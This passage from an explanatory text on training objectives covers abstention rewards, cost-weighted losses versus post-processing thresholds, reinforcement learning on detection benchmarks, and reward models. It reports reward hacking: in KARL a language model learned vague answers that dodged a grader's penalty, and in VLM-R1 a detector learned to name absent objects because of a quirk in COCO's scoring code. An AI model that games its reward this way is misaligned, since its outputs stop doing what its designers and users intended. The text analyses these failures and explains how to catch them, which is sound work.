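Developers can also reward abstention during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" can significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. But *KARL* (2026) found that when a language model graded answers as right, wrong or abstained, training encouraged vague answers. The grader counted a vague answer as right if it happened to include the correct answer and as an abstention if it didn't, so it avoided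 the penalty for wrong answers. The researchers fixed this by first searching for phrases such as "I don't know" and having the grader judge only the remaining answers.

### Captions and questions about images

Vision-language models learn to describe photographs with the same next-token loss, which can lead them to name objects that usually appear in a scene instead of those in the photograph. Suppose that in accurate captions of laid tables, the words "a plate, a knife and a" are followed by "fork" 90% of the time and "spoon" 10% of the time. A model that ignores the photograph does best by giving "fork" a probability of 0.9, and its average loss on the next word is 0.33. A model that recognises the cutlery every time can reduce that loss to 0.

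Looking at the photograph therefore lowers the loss, but only by 0.33 on one word of the caption. If forks and spoons were equally common, the gain would be 0.69, so training does more to teach the model to tell two objects apart when both are common. When the cutlery is too small or blurred to identify, the model's best prediction is still 0.9 for "fork". If it writes the most likely word, it will name a fork every time, including on the one table in ten that has a spoon. A blind person who asks what is on the table would probably rather hear that the model can't tell.

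Standard tests of these models mostly check whether they recognise objects, read text or answer short factual questions. In *OmniAlign-V*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue that open models had caught up with commercial ones on such tests but remained far behind on human preference. To find out why, they tested language models on text-only questions, comparing the originals with versions extended to handle images. The table gives their results on two benchmarks of open-ended answers, where higher is better.

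| Original model | Version that handles images | AlpacaEval 2, original | AlpacaEval 2, with images | ArenaHard, original | ArenaHard, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2.5-7B | InternVL2-8B | 27.58 | 3.35 | 27.06 | 4.65 |
| Qwen2-7B | Qwen2VL-7B | 24.47 | 3.85 | 32.84 | 6.46 |
| LLaMA3-8B | MiniCPM-V2.5 | 30.19 | 7.33 | 31.96 | 8.05 |
| Hermes2-llama3-70b | InternVL2-76B | 46.09 | 8.32 | 57.40 | 16.17 |

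Every model lost at least two thirds of its score. This is likely because developers teach models to handle images by training them on simple questions with short factual answers, which were easy to collect and score. Cross-entropy then rewards short factual answers to everything. *M2-omni* (2025) describes a similar problem in a model that handles several media. After instruction training, its answers were often too brief, irrelevant or hallucinated, so its developers added a stage of preference training.

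Zhao and colleagues first tried to repair the damage by replacing 40,000 older text conversations in one model's training data with higher-quality ones. The model got better at writing answers that people like to text questions, but this did not carry over to questions about images. Its win rate against GPT-3.5 on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 31.7% to 72.9%, but its win rate on WildVision, which tests open-ended questions about images, fell from 18.4% to 16.8%. Its scores on standard image tests also dropped slightly.

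They then built a dataset of about 200,000 examples pairing open-ended questions about photographs, charts and posters with long, detailed answers. Training on it improved the models' results on preference benchmarks, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same or rose. The models could evidently do well on both kinds of test, but the earlier training examples had taught them to do well only on the standard ones.

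AlpacaEval 2, ArenaHard and WildVision use a language model as the judge, so they only estimate what people would choose. Some of the improvement may come from longer answers, as it did with the Reddit summaries. A tourist who asks what a cathedral's arches show about its history may well want several paragraphs, but someone who photographs a medicine packet to find the expiry date wants the short factual answer that models learned to give from the older datasets.

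## Choosing whether to put a preference into the loss or apply it after training

The penalty for wrong answers on a test determines how sure a language model should be before it answers. The same calculation applies wherever one error is worse than another. Engineers can build this difference into training by multiplying the loss on each example by the severity of getting it wrong. Or they can train with the ordinary loss, so that the model gives accurate probabilities, and account for severity afterwards by applying a fixed rule to the model's output, which is called post-processing.

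### The same decision by two routes

Suppose a hospital wants a model to flag chest X-rays that may show pneumonia. A false alarm leads to some unnecessary tests, but a missed case can be fatal. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a missed case that is 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

If a patient has pneumonia with probability q, flagging the X-ray costs 1 − q on average and ignoring it costs 99q. Flagging is cheaper when q is above 1%. In general:

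threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

For the hospital, missing one case of pneumonia is as bad as raising 99 false alarms. If a hundred patients each have a 1% chance of pneumonia, flagging all of them causes about 99 false alarms and flagging none misses about one case, so the two choices are equally bad.

In weighted training, the loss is −99 log p for an X-ray that shows pneumonia and −log(1 − p) for one that doesn't, where p is the model's output. The average loss is lowest at

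p = 99q / (99q + 1 − q)

| True probability of pneumonia | Output with the lowest weighted loss |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 84% |
| 30% | 98% |
| 70% | 99.6% |

The weighted model's output passes 50% exactly where the true probability passes 1%, so a hospital that flags every patient above 50% on the weighted model flags the same patients as one that flags every patient above 1% on the ordinary model. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) shows that the two procedures are equally good if learning is perfect and the weights match the costs.

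The weighted model's outputs are no longer probabilities, though. A doctor who reads 84% as the chance of pneumonia overestimates it by a factor of 17. The hospital can undo the weighting by dividing the odds by 99, which turns 50% (odds of 1 to 1) back into 1% (odds of 1 to 99).

### Probabilities accurate enough for a threshold

A threshold of 1% works as intended only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about one in a hundred of the X-rays it scores at 1% show pneumonia. Cross-entropy and squared error encourage calibration because their average is lowest only when the output equals the true probability. Statisticians call such losses strictly proper. Absolute error is not strictly proper, because for any patient with less than a 50% chance of pneumonia, its average is lowest at an output of 0. No threshold could then separate a patient at 0.1% from one at 5%.

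A model can be calibrated and still not help anyone decide which patients to flag, for example if it predicts the hospital's average rate for every patient.

Trained networks are often somewhat miscalibrated. Engineers can correct this by comparing the outputs on held-out examples with how often the disease occurred, then adjusting the outputs to match. At low thresholds this takes a lot of data. Among 1,000 X-rays with a true probability of 1%, there will usually be between 4 and 16 pneumonia cases, so the hospital would struggle to tell 1% from 0.5% or 1.5%.

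### Training without the costs

For over two decades, researchers have discussed where to put the costs. Pedro Domingos's MetaCost algorithm (1999) puts them into the labels by estimating each training example's class probabilities, relabelling the example with the class that has the lowest expected cost, and training a new model on the result. With costs of 99 to 1, a healthy patient's X-ray with an estimated 5% chance of pneumonia would be relabelled as pneumonia. Charles Elkan derived the two-class threshold in 2001. According to *THORS* (2018), he also argued that changing the balance of examples in the training data has little effect on standard decision trees. Vanderschueren and colleagues concluded in 2022 that including the costs in the decision matters more than whether they enter during or after training.

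Many engineers still expect weighted training to do better on the user's costs. The usual reason, according to *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026), is that aligning the training objective with the evaluation measure should improve performance. Autor and colleagues call this the "aligned learning premise" and tested it on two kinds of images.

The medical test used 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with one disease or with "no finding", and a 121-layer network pretrained on ImageNet. The other test used a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart CIFAR-100. In most tests, one class had 99 times the weight of each other class. On CIFAR, the hardest class got the larger weight because the model was already nearly perfect on the rest. A further test weighted each X-ray class by the inverse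 of its frequency.

They trained five models with the weights and five without. For the models trained without them, they multiplied each class's probability by its weight and rescaled the results to add up to 1. For example, this changes probabilities of 5% cat and 95% dog to 84% cat and 16% dog. They then scored both groups on the weighted loss, where lower is better, and on classification utility, a weighted measure of correct decisions where higher is better. The table gives the averages.

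| Class with extra weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, adjusted afterwards | Reduction | Utility, weighted training | Utility, adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 0.355 | 0.363 |
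| All X-ray classes, by inverse frequency | 0.723 | 0.696 | 3.7% | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Adjusting the model after training gave a lower weighted loss than weighted training in all seven tests, even though only weighted training used that loss. In every test except infiltration, the worst of the five adjusted runs had a lower loss than the best weighted-training run. For pneumonia, the adjusted model had a lower loss after every pass through the data.

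The effect on decisions was smaller. Utility rose by about 6% for pneumonia and not at all for cardiomegaly or infiltration. For cats, a 27% reduction in loss raised utility by only 0.1%, because nearly all the decisions were already correct.

For pneumonia, Autor and colleagues also scored the models trained without weights before adjusting them. These models did significantly worse than those trained with weights, so the preference has to be included at some stage. An engineer who compared only these two options would conclude that weighting the loss works.

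The evidence comes from a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. The experiments cover only image classification with large networks, and most put a very high weight on one class. The researchers also reported each model's best result on the test images at any point in training, which makes both procedures look better than they would in use. The effect may also depend on the number of classes. In *Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025) earlier varied the loss of a network that only predicted whether an X-ray showed pneumonia. Autor and colleagues describe the differences in that study as statistically significant but economically small.

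### Choosing and learning

Autor and colleagues explain their results by separating two effects of a loss. The loss determines the best output given what the model has learned about an image, and its gradient shapes what the model learns. Caplin and colleagues had already found that changing the loss changed the network's learning, much as it would for a person for whom learning takes effort.

The main theorem in *Misaligned by Design* concerns only the model's outputs. It states that, under the weighted loss, the best output for each class is the expected benefit of choosing that class, divided by the sum of expected benefits for all classes. It assumes that no benefit is negative, that every class has at least one choice with a positive benefit, and that the unweighted loss is strictly proper. Under these assumptions, weighting the loss leads to the right decisions given whatever the model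 has learned.

But weighting can also make the loss fall less when the model learns more. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance of pneumonia to a group of X-rays, and more training would let it split them into equal groups at 30% and 70%. In weighted training, the best output is 99% for the whole group before the split, and 98% and 99.6% for the two groups after it. These outputs are so close that the loss barely falls. The table shows the reduction in average loss for this group and for one near the hospital's threshold. The weights are 1.98 and 0.02, which have a ratio of 99 to 1 and an average of 1.

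| What the model learns | Reduction in ordinary loss | Reduction in weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| To split a 50% group into 30% and 70% | 0.0823 | 0.0034 |
| To split a 1% group into 0.2% and 1.8% | 0.0037 | 0.0041 |

Weighting makes the gain from splitting the 50% group about 25 times smaller, but slightly increases the gain from splitting the 1% group. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting can increase the reward for learning at extreme probabilities. The results are poorer even though the hospital would flag patients at 30% and 70% anyway, and so seems to have little need to tell them apart. A likely reason is that a network learns what pneumonia looks like largely from clearer cases, and then uses the same visual signs to judge doubtful ones.

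Noise may also have contributed. Only about 190 of the training X-rays, or 0.3%, showed pneumonia, and with 99-to-1 weighting they account for nearly a quarter of the total weight. Quirks of those few images can therefore have a large effect on training. Autor and colleagues reject a related statistical explanation because, if it were correct, the models trained without weights would do better even before adjustment. But those unadjusted models did badly because they didn't account for the costs, so this comparison can't rule out noise.

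Gans extends the argument to a general theorem about yes-or-no outcomes. He treats training as a trade-off between lowering the loss and the difficulty of telling cases apart, which may come from limited data, a small network or penalties that keep the model simple. He assumes that putting costs into the loss reduces the reward for telling cases apart at every probability. He also assumes that, of the models trained with and without the costs, one is at least as informative as the other for every possible decision. Under these assumptions, training without the costs is at least as good for any user who always chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, whatever their costs are.

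Choosing a different threshold can't recover information that a model never learned. Suppose 8 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and a hospital assigns a penalty of 1 to each false alarm and 99 to each missed case. It therefore flags patients whose probability of pneumonia is above 1%. One model sorts the patients into two equal groups with probabilities of 0.2% and 1.4%. Flagging the 1.4% group causes 493 false alarms and misses one case, for a total penalty of 592. A less informative model sorts the patients into equal groups at 0.7% and 0.9%, so the hospital flags nobody and misses all eight cases, for a penalty of 792. Lowering the threshold to flag the 0.9% group would raise the penalty to 842.

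Gans shows that the theorem's assumption about rewards holds for weighted cross-entropy only if neither weight is above 1. Weights of 1.98 and 0.02 violate this condition, and in the table above weighting did increase the gain from splitting the 1% group. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, both gains would be half as large, which is smaller than with the ordinary loss. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the weights averaged 1 across ten classes, which puts the weight on cats at about 9.2. Gans's result for two classes therefore doesn't explain the largest reduction that Autor and colleagues found.

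### When the costs belong in the loss

Rare classes are the usual reason for weighting. If 10 patients in 1,000 have pneumonia, their X-rays contribute little to an ordinary loss. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) explains that weighting the classes equally has the same effect as copying examples. Here, each pneumonia image would appear 990 times and each healthy one 10 times. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) reports that weighting has a strong effect early in training, so it may help an engineer who can't train for long. But rarity alone didn't favour weighting in the X-ray tests, where pneumonia was the rarest of the four diseases and benefited most from leaving the weights out.

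Some of the theoretical support for weighting comes from comparisons with an unadjusted model. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) analyses the retraining of a network's last layer and finds that weighting gives a lower error on the worse-served class when the classes are only mildly separated, but the unweighted model does better when they are far apart. The unweighted model keeps the cut-off it learned in training, which favours the common class, so moving the cut-off might remove some of the advantage of weighting.

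*A weighted-likelihood framework for class imbalance in Bayesian prediction models* (2025) recommends weighting partly because 0.5 is then often a suitable threshold, so researchers don't have to estimate one for each study. On data about drugs that may damage the liver, weighting left accuracy at 0.70 and raised balanced accuracy, which counts each class equally, from 0.65 to 0.66. This convenience matters less if the hospital knows how bad a missed case is relative to a false alarm, because it can then calculate the threshold from the formula, which doesn't depend on how rare the disease is.

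The case for weighting is stronger when a model is too small to learn everything. Suppose 5% of patients have a 50% chance of pneumonia and the other 95% have a 1% chance. The model can learn only one more distinction, and can split either group as in the table above. With the ordinary loss, splitting the 50% group lowers the average by 0.05 × 0.0823 = 0.0041, and splitting the 1% group lowers it by 0.95 × 0.0037 = 0.0035. Training therefore favours splitting the 50% group, although the hospital would flag all those patients anyway. With the weighted loss, the reductions are 0.0002 and 0.0039, so training favours splitting the 1% group, which lets the hospital stop flagging the patients at 0.2%. Gans's theorem doesn't apply here, because the two possible models are more informative about different patients. A large network could learn both distinctions.

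Post-processing sometimes needs information that the model doesn't output. Most box detectors give a probability that an object is present but only a single value for each edge, so a rule applied afterwards can't add more room where the edge is uncertain. In the user study by Strafforello and colleagues, people chose boxes from a detector fine-tuned to favour larger boxes far more often than boxes enlarged by a fixed factor of 1.5. The researchers suggest that the fixed factor did worse because it enlarged every box equally and kept its proportions.

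They also suspect that the ideal factor is between 1.1 and 1.5, so 1.5 may have been too large. A fairer comparison would enlarge the original boxes by about 1.2, to match the fine-tuned detector's average, or by more for small objects than for large ones. Enlarging the boxes would need no training, whereas the fine-tuning took 100,000 steps.

Detectors that output coordinates as tokens, like Pix2seq, already give a probability for every possible position of an edge. If cutting into an object is ten times as bad as leaving the same amount of extra room, software could place the box's right-hand edge where the object's true edge has only a 1-in-11 chance of lying further out. This would apply the preference after training and still leave more room where the model is less certain.

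A single threshold is also not enough when the cost of an error varies from case to case and engineers know that cost only for the training examples. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* tests several ways of training with such costs, including weighting each example by its cost and having the model predict a number whose sign gives the class and whose size gives the cost. If those predictions are accurate, a rule applied after training can use them too.

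### Conditions that favour each choice

Post-processing is the better choice when the relative harm of different errors may change or differ between users. If a hospital runs short of beds and decides that a missed case is only 19 times as bad as a false alarm, it can raise the threshold from 1% to 5% and keep the same model. Gans makes a similar point about language models. A strict service and a lenient one can use the same model to estimate whether an answer is acceptable, each with its own threshold. Developers can also train the model that writes the answers to favour one balance of, say, helpfulness and caution. This works well if everyone wants that balance, but users who want another will have fewer suitable answers to choose from.

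Post-processing also depends on someone applying the rule correctly. Gans cites a study by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) in which many radiologists overrode an AI system's confident predictions with less accurate judgements of their own, even though they knew its probabilities were well calibrated. In Gans's model, putting the costs into the loss is better when it saves users enough attention to make up for the lost information. But he points out that a simpler display, such as a few risk levels or an explicit recommendation, can often save the same attention without changing the training.

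Weighted training is more promising when the costs are stable and the model is small, when there is little time for training, or when the output lacks the probabilities a rule would need. An engineer who is unsure can train both ways, adjust the outputs of the unweighted model, and then compare the results on the user's costs. She should choose any threshold on examples that are not used in the final comparison. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026) lists tuning the threshold on the test data among the flaws that researchers blame for conflicting results on a popular benchmark.

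## Training a vision model directly on a benchmark score

An engineer who knows how a benchmark scores a detector can also try to train the detector on that score with reinforcement learning. In 2023, Pinto and colleagues used this method to raise several vision scores by wide margins. In 2025, another team rewarded a model for its mean average precision (mAP), but the model's mAP on the benchmark fell.

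### From a score to a gradient

Once a model has learned to imitate annotations, Pinto and colleagues raise the probability of its better-scoring outputs with a method called REINFORCE, which rests on one equation:

∇E[R(x, y)] = E[R(x, y) · ∇log P(y | x)]

x is the image, y is an output sampled from the model, R is the reward, and P(y | x) is the probability the model gives to y. E is the average over the model's outputs, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters.

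The equation follows from writing out the average reward, which is the sum of P(y | x) · R(x, y) over all possible outputs y. Changing the parameters changes the probabilities but not the reward for any given output, so the gradient is the sum of R · ∇P. Because ∇log P equals ∇P / P, this is the same as the sum of P · R · ∇log P, an average that a computer can estimate by sampling outputs. The reward appears only as a multiplier, so it does not have to be differentiable.

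Suppose a detector puts a box in one of two places, with an IoU of 0.52 in 30% of samples and 0.48 in the other 70%, and a box counts as correct if its IoU passes a cut-off of 0.5. Moving either box by a hundredth of a pixel doesn't change the score. But the average number of correct boxes is 0.3, and moving one percentage point of probability to the better place raises it to 0.31. Because this average changes smoothly with the probabilities, training can use its gradient.

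Gradient estimates from single samples are noisy, so Pinto and colleagues subtract the reward of a second sample, called the baseline, from the reward of the first. Suppose a model is equally likely to find three dogs in a photograph (reward 3) or two (reward 2). Raising one parameter by a small unit adds 0.5 units to the log-probability of the better output and subtracts 0.5 units from that of the worse one. The table gives the estimated gradient for each pair of samples.

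| First sample | Second sample | Estimate without baseline | Estimate with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three dogs | Three dogs | 1.5 | 0 |
| Three dogs | Two dogs | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Two dogs | Three dogs | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Two dogs | Two dogs | −1.0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The average step is the same with or without the baseline, because the second sample is independent of the first and the average of ∇log P is always zero. But without the baseline, half the steps would push the parameter the wrong way, while with it none do.

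In an image captioning experiment by Pinto and colleagues, reinforcement learning made good captions common that had been rare after imitation alone. The model trained only on annotations already wrote some captions with very high rewards, but its probabilities were a poor guide to which ones. Even the most probable of 10,000 captions from that model had a much lower reward than captions from the model trained with rewards.

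### What the 2023 experiments rewarded

The table shows the main results. Panoptic segmentation labels every pixel with a class and assigns it to a particular object, and panoptic quality is its usual score. Average recall is the share of annotated objects that a detector finds with at most 100 boxes per image, averaged over classes and IoU cut-offs.

| Task and score | After imitation | After reward training |
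|---|---|---|
| Object detection, mAP | 39.2 | 54.3 |
| Object detection, average recall | 54.4 | 68.4 |
| Panoptic segmentation, panoptic quality | 43.1 | 46.1 |
| Adding colour to grey photographs, "colourfulness" | 0.41 | 1.79 |

These were large gains for 2023. Pix2seq, with an image network of the same size and several special techniques, had reached an mAP of 47.1. After reward training, the segmentation model using images 512 pixels wide slightly outscored its original version using images 1,280 pixels wide.

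For detection and segmentation, the researchers wrote substitute rewards instead of using the benchmark scores themselves. REINFORCE needs a reward for each output, but mAP can't be split into a sum of values for single images because COCO ranks the boxes from all images together. Panoptic quality can't be split this way either.

The reward for recall was the number of annotated objects found, minus 0.3 for each extra box on an object that already had one. There was no penalty for a box drawn where there was no object. This may suit someone searching a photo archive, who would rather look through some wrong results than miss a picture, but it suits a carmaker badly, because stray boxes are worse than duplicates for a carmaker.

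For mAP, Pinto and colleagues averaged the recall reward over several IoU cut-offs and weighted the classes by how often they occur. They trained the confidences separately, using an ordinary loss to teach the model to predict the IoU of its own boxes. Stray boxes with low confidence could then do little harm to mAP. Some of the gain in mAP from 39.2 to 54.3 may therefore come from better ranking rather than from the reward.

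For segmentation, the reward was the sum of the IoUs of all matched regions, minus 0.3 for each predicted region without a match. If a region would have an IoU of 0.7 when the object is there, drawing it raises the average reward whenever the model assigns the object a probability above 30%. The 0.3 weight works like the penalty for wrong answers in a language test, and a user who minds false regions more would want a larger weight.

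The colour reward multiplied two numbers, the share of pixels with a clear colour and a measure of how evenly the picture's colours were spread across seven ranges of hue. The share of clearly coloured pixels rose from 0.46 to 0.97. The formula does not use the original photograph, so a green face counts as much as a pink one. The researchers present example pictures as evidence that the results look better, and many do look livelier, but no viewers were surveyed. Training lasted only 1,000 steps and started from a model that had learned plausible colours, which is probably why the skies stayed blue.

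Pinto and colleagues plotted reward and score together during training for detection and segmentation, and found no significant divergence. But they warn that the scores might differ significantly from what people need in real use, and that a model may exploit weaknesses in the definition of a reward. One remedy they suggest is to reward success at the real task, for example by training a robot's vision on the probability that its gripper picks up the object.

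### Rewarding mAP and getting less of it

Reward hacking occurs when a model obtains a high reward with outputs that don't do what its designers wanted. The language model in *KARL* that learned to give vague answers is one example. *VLM-R1* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example from object detection.

They started from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model with about 3 billion parameters. Each prompt listed objects to find, and the model had to return a box and a name for each one in the photograph. The training prompts also included one to three descriptions taken from other examples, so the model would learn to leave out things that weren't there.

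The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), extends the idea of a baseline. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and the software compares every reward with the average of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The researchers tried several rewards and tested the results on a version of COCO without the most crowded categories.

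| Training | mAP on filtered COCO |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 14.2 |
| Imitating annotations | 18.5 |
| Reward: AP at an IoU cut-off of 0.5 | 11.4 |
| Reward: mAP | 11.8 |
| Reward: mAP with a penalty for surplus boxes | 21.1 |

After training with a reward named after the benchmark score, the model scored lower on that benchmark than it had before. The three reward-trained models ranked in the same order on a second benchmark, OVDEval.

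Shen and colleagues trace the failure to a detail of COCO's official scoring code, which leaves out any category with no annotated object when it computes mAP. On a full test set this hardly matters, because nearly every category occurs somewhere. During training, however, the code scored one photograph at a time, so it left out every category absent from that photograph.

Suppose the prompt asks for dogs, bicycles and umbrellas, and the photograph shows one dog. The model's box on the dog has an IoU of 0.92, which passes nine of COCO's ten cut-offs, so AP for dogs is 0.9. The penalty multiplies the reward by the ratio of annotated boxes to predicted boxes, capped at 1.

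| Answer | AP for dogs | Bicycles and umbrellas | mAP | Penalty factor | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.9 | Skipped | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Dog, bicycle, umbrella | 0.9 | Skipped | 0.9 | 1/3 | 0.3 |

Without the penalty, the two invented objects don't lower the reward, so training on this photograph alone would favour neither answer. But suppose another photograph contains a dog and a bicycle that is hard to see, and two of the eight answers locate the bicycle correctly. Those two earn 0.9. The other six earn only 0.45, because their AP for bicycles is 0, which halves the mean over the two categories. The advantages are +1.73 for naming the bicycle and −0.58 for leaving it out. In photographs without a bicycle, naming one doesn't change the reward. Training therefore only pushes the model towards naming more objects.

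The penalty discourages guesses that are more likely to be wrong than right. If the dog is clearly visible and the model has a probability q of being right about the bicycle, naming both scores 0.45 + 0.45q on average, while naming only the dog scores 0.9 − 0.45q. Naming the bicycle therefore raises the average score only when q is above 50%. Without the penalty, it would raise the score at any probability above zero.

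The model's habit of naming everything lowers its benchmark score. Every test prompt listed all 80 COCO categories. Suppose 10 of 100 photographs contain a bicycle and the model draws one bicycle box in each of the 100. The benchmark code ranks all 100 boxes together, and because Shen and colleagues gave every box a confidence of 1, the 90 false ones can't be ranked below the 10 real ones. AP for bicycles is then roughly 0.1, even if the boxes around the real bicycles are perfect. Training uses the same formula but applies it to one photograph at a time, so it doesn't count the false bicycles.

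The length of the model's answers supports this account. With AP at 0.5 as the reward, answers grew dramatically during training, and they grew most when the researchers left out a term that keeps the model close to its starting point. With the penalty for surplus boxes, answers stayed short. That penalty discourages boxes for absent categories and also repeated boxes for the same object, which the model produced too. The comparison therefore shows that surplus boxes caused the damage, but not how much of it came from each kind.

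The penalty also has drawbacks. One surplus box halves the reward for a photograph with one object but reduces it by only 9% for a photograph with ten. It makes no difference whether the box covers a harmless patch of wall or lies across the road. If an annotator overlooked a bicycle, a correct box on it also counts as surplus. Shen and colleagues note that the penalty can make the model more conservative and so slightly reduce recall.

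Whether a better reward helped also depended on the training data. The score of 21.1 came from training on a dataset with full descriptions of objects. Training on COCO, whose category names are mostly single words, brought mAP down to 12.6. The researchers suspect such simple prompts give the model too little to reason about.

### Rewards that close more loopholes

Later systems use detection rewards other than mAP. *VisionReasoner* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) matches predicted boxes one-to-one with annotated boxes. Each matched pair with an IoU above 0.5 adds 1 / max(N, K) to the reward, where N is the number of annotated boxes and K the number of predicted ones. A second box on the same object has no match, so it earns nothing. Predicting more boxes than are annotated lowers the value of every good match, and missing boxes leave the total below 1.

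The overlap term gives no extra credit for accuracy beyond its cut-off, so Liu and colleagues add a similar reward for boxes whose coordinates are within 10 pixels of the annotation, and another for centre points within 30 pixels. Their model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and gets a further reward if the reasoning has no repeated sentences. When they left this reward out, the reasoning became longer and more repetitive, and results were worse on several datasets.

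Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Artemis*, also use one-to-one pairs, and combine five terms:

reward = ⅓ (GIoU + correct label + F1) × (smaller box count / larger box count) × (1 − share of annotated boxes missed)

GIoU is higher for an exact box than for a loose one, and higher for a near miss than for a distant one. The label term reduces the reward if the model draws a box around a dog and calls it a bicycle. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so it falls when boxes are wrong or missing. The two factors outside the brackets lower the whole reward if the number of boxes is wrong or the model misses an object. Sun and colleagues describe a reward as a learning signal, not a measure of performance, which may explain why their formula doesn't resemble any benchmark.

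Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a newer, simpler reward in *EmbodiedMind*, a model for robots. It multiplies F1, which penalizes surplus and missing boxes, by the mean IoU of the valid pairs, which penalizes loose boxes. The reward uses only the boxes' positions, so a model that must also name several kinds of object would need another term for the names.

The table shows all of these rewards for a photograph of two dogs, again with a prompt for dogs, bicycles and umbrellas. The loose boxes have an IoU of 0.72 and lie inside the annotated ones. The figures assume a cut-off of 0.5 for F1 and, for the reward of Sun and colleagues, GIoU averaged over the pairs.

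| Answer | Plain mAP | Shen and colleagues | Liu and colleagues, overlap term | Sun and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both dogs, exact boxes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One dog exact, one missing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Both dogs exact, plus an invented bicycle and umbrella | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Both dogs, loose boxes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.72 |

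Only plain mAP gives the invented objects full marks. The formulas in the other four columns penalize them but weigh errors differently. The reward of Sun and colleagues penalizes missing one dog more than inventing two objects, which would suit a search for survivors in drone photographs. The remaining three score those two answers equally. Plain mAP and the version with the penalty score loose boxes as low as a missing dog, and few people looking at the photograph would agree with that. An engineer who picks one of these formulas to stop reward hacking also chooses which errors matter most, and should check that choice against the intended use.

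Published mAP figures don't show which reward is best, because the studies also differ in how they set confidences and in their training data. mAP depends on how boxes are ranked by confidence. Liu and colleagues derive each box's confidence from its size, while Shen and colleagues and Sun and colleagues set all confidences to 1. Sun and colleagues raised COCO mAP from 15.4 to 31.0, but their model first learned to imitate 80,000 COCO examples. A version rewarded for locating single described objects, but not for detection, reached 27.5, and adding the detection reward raised this to 30.7.

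### Checks before a training run

An engineer can test a reward before training by writing a dozen bad answers by hand and scoring them, which takes less than an hour. For a detector, she could name every category in the prompt, draw each box twice, cover the whole photograph with one box, put the wrong names on the right boxes, or return nothing. If any of these scores as high as a good answer, training may well lead the model to it. The three-category example above would have exposed the problem with plain mAP before Shen and colleagues trained anything. The colour reward fails the same test, because a picture made of seven equal stripes, one in each range of hue, would score at least 1.95, more than the 1.79 that Pinto and colleagues reached with real photographs.

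The same exercise works with outputs that users are known to like. Viewers in the study by Strafforello and colleagues favoured slightly enlarged boxes. An mAP reward would give those boxes at most 0.7, and so would train the detector to draw tighter ones.

A score's name doesn't specify how the code handles absent categories, answers it can't parse, empty lists, or boxes of equal confidence, so the engineer needs to read the scoring code. She should also check whether scoring single images gives the same result as scoring a whole dataset. To test this, she can take the untrained model's answers for a few hundred images, add an invented object to each answer, and compute both the average reward and the benchmark score. If the score drops and the reward doesn't, the reward omits something that the benchmark measures.

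Once training starts, answer length is the easiest warning sign to monitor, because measuring it needs no annotations. Answers can also grow longer for good reasons. A detector that used to stop too early, as Pix2seq did, should list more objects after training on recall, and Liu and colleagues found that their model wrote slightly longer reasoning for harder questions, averaging 71 words against 62 for simple category names. Comparing the number of boxes per image with the number of annotated objects helps to distinguish useful growth from a fault. If the photographs contain three objects on average and the model has gone from two boxes to three, it is probably finding more of them, but if it has gone to thirty, the engineer should stop the run and look at the answers.

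## Training on a learned model of human choices, and when to stop

Engineers can calculate a reward for bounding boxes because each photograph comes with annotated boxes. Nobody has a formula for how good a picture looks or how helpful an answer is, so developers use a reward model to predict what people would choose. This worked well for the Reddit summaries and InstructGPT, but the reward model only approximates people's preferences, and long training can favour outputs that get high rewards but that people don't rate highly.

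### Turning choices into a reward

Most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It converts the difference between two rewards into the probability that a person chooses output A over output B:

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose a reward model gives one picture of a sports car a reward of 2.1 and another 1.1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that someone chooses the first is 0.73. Rewards of 12.1 and 11.1 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference.

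The training loss is −ln P for the picture the rater chose. Here it is 0.31 if the rater chose the first picture and 1.31 if they chose the second. If 73 out of 100 raters choose the first, the average loss is lowest when the difference is about 1. For a 60% majority it is lowest at a difference of 0.41, and for a 95% majority at 2.94.

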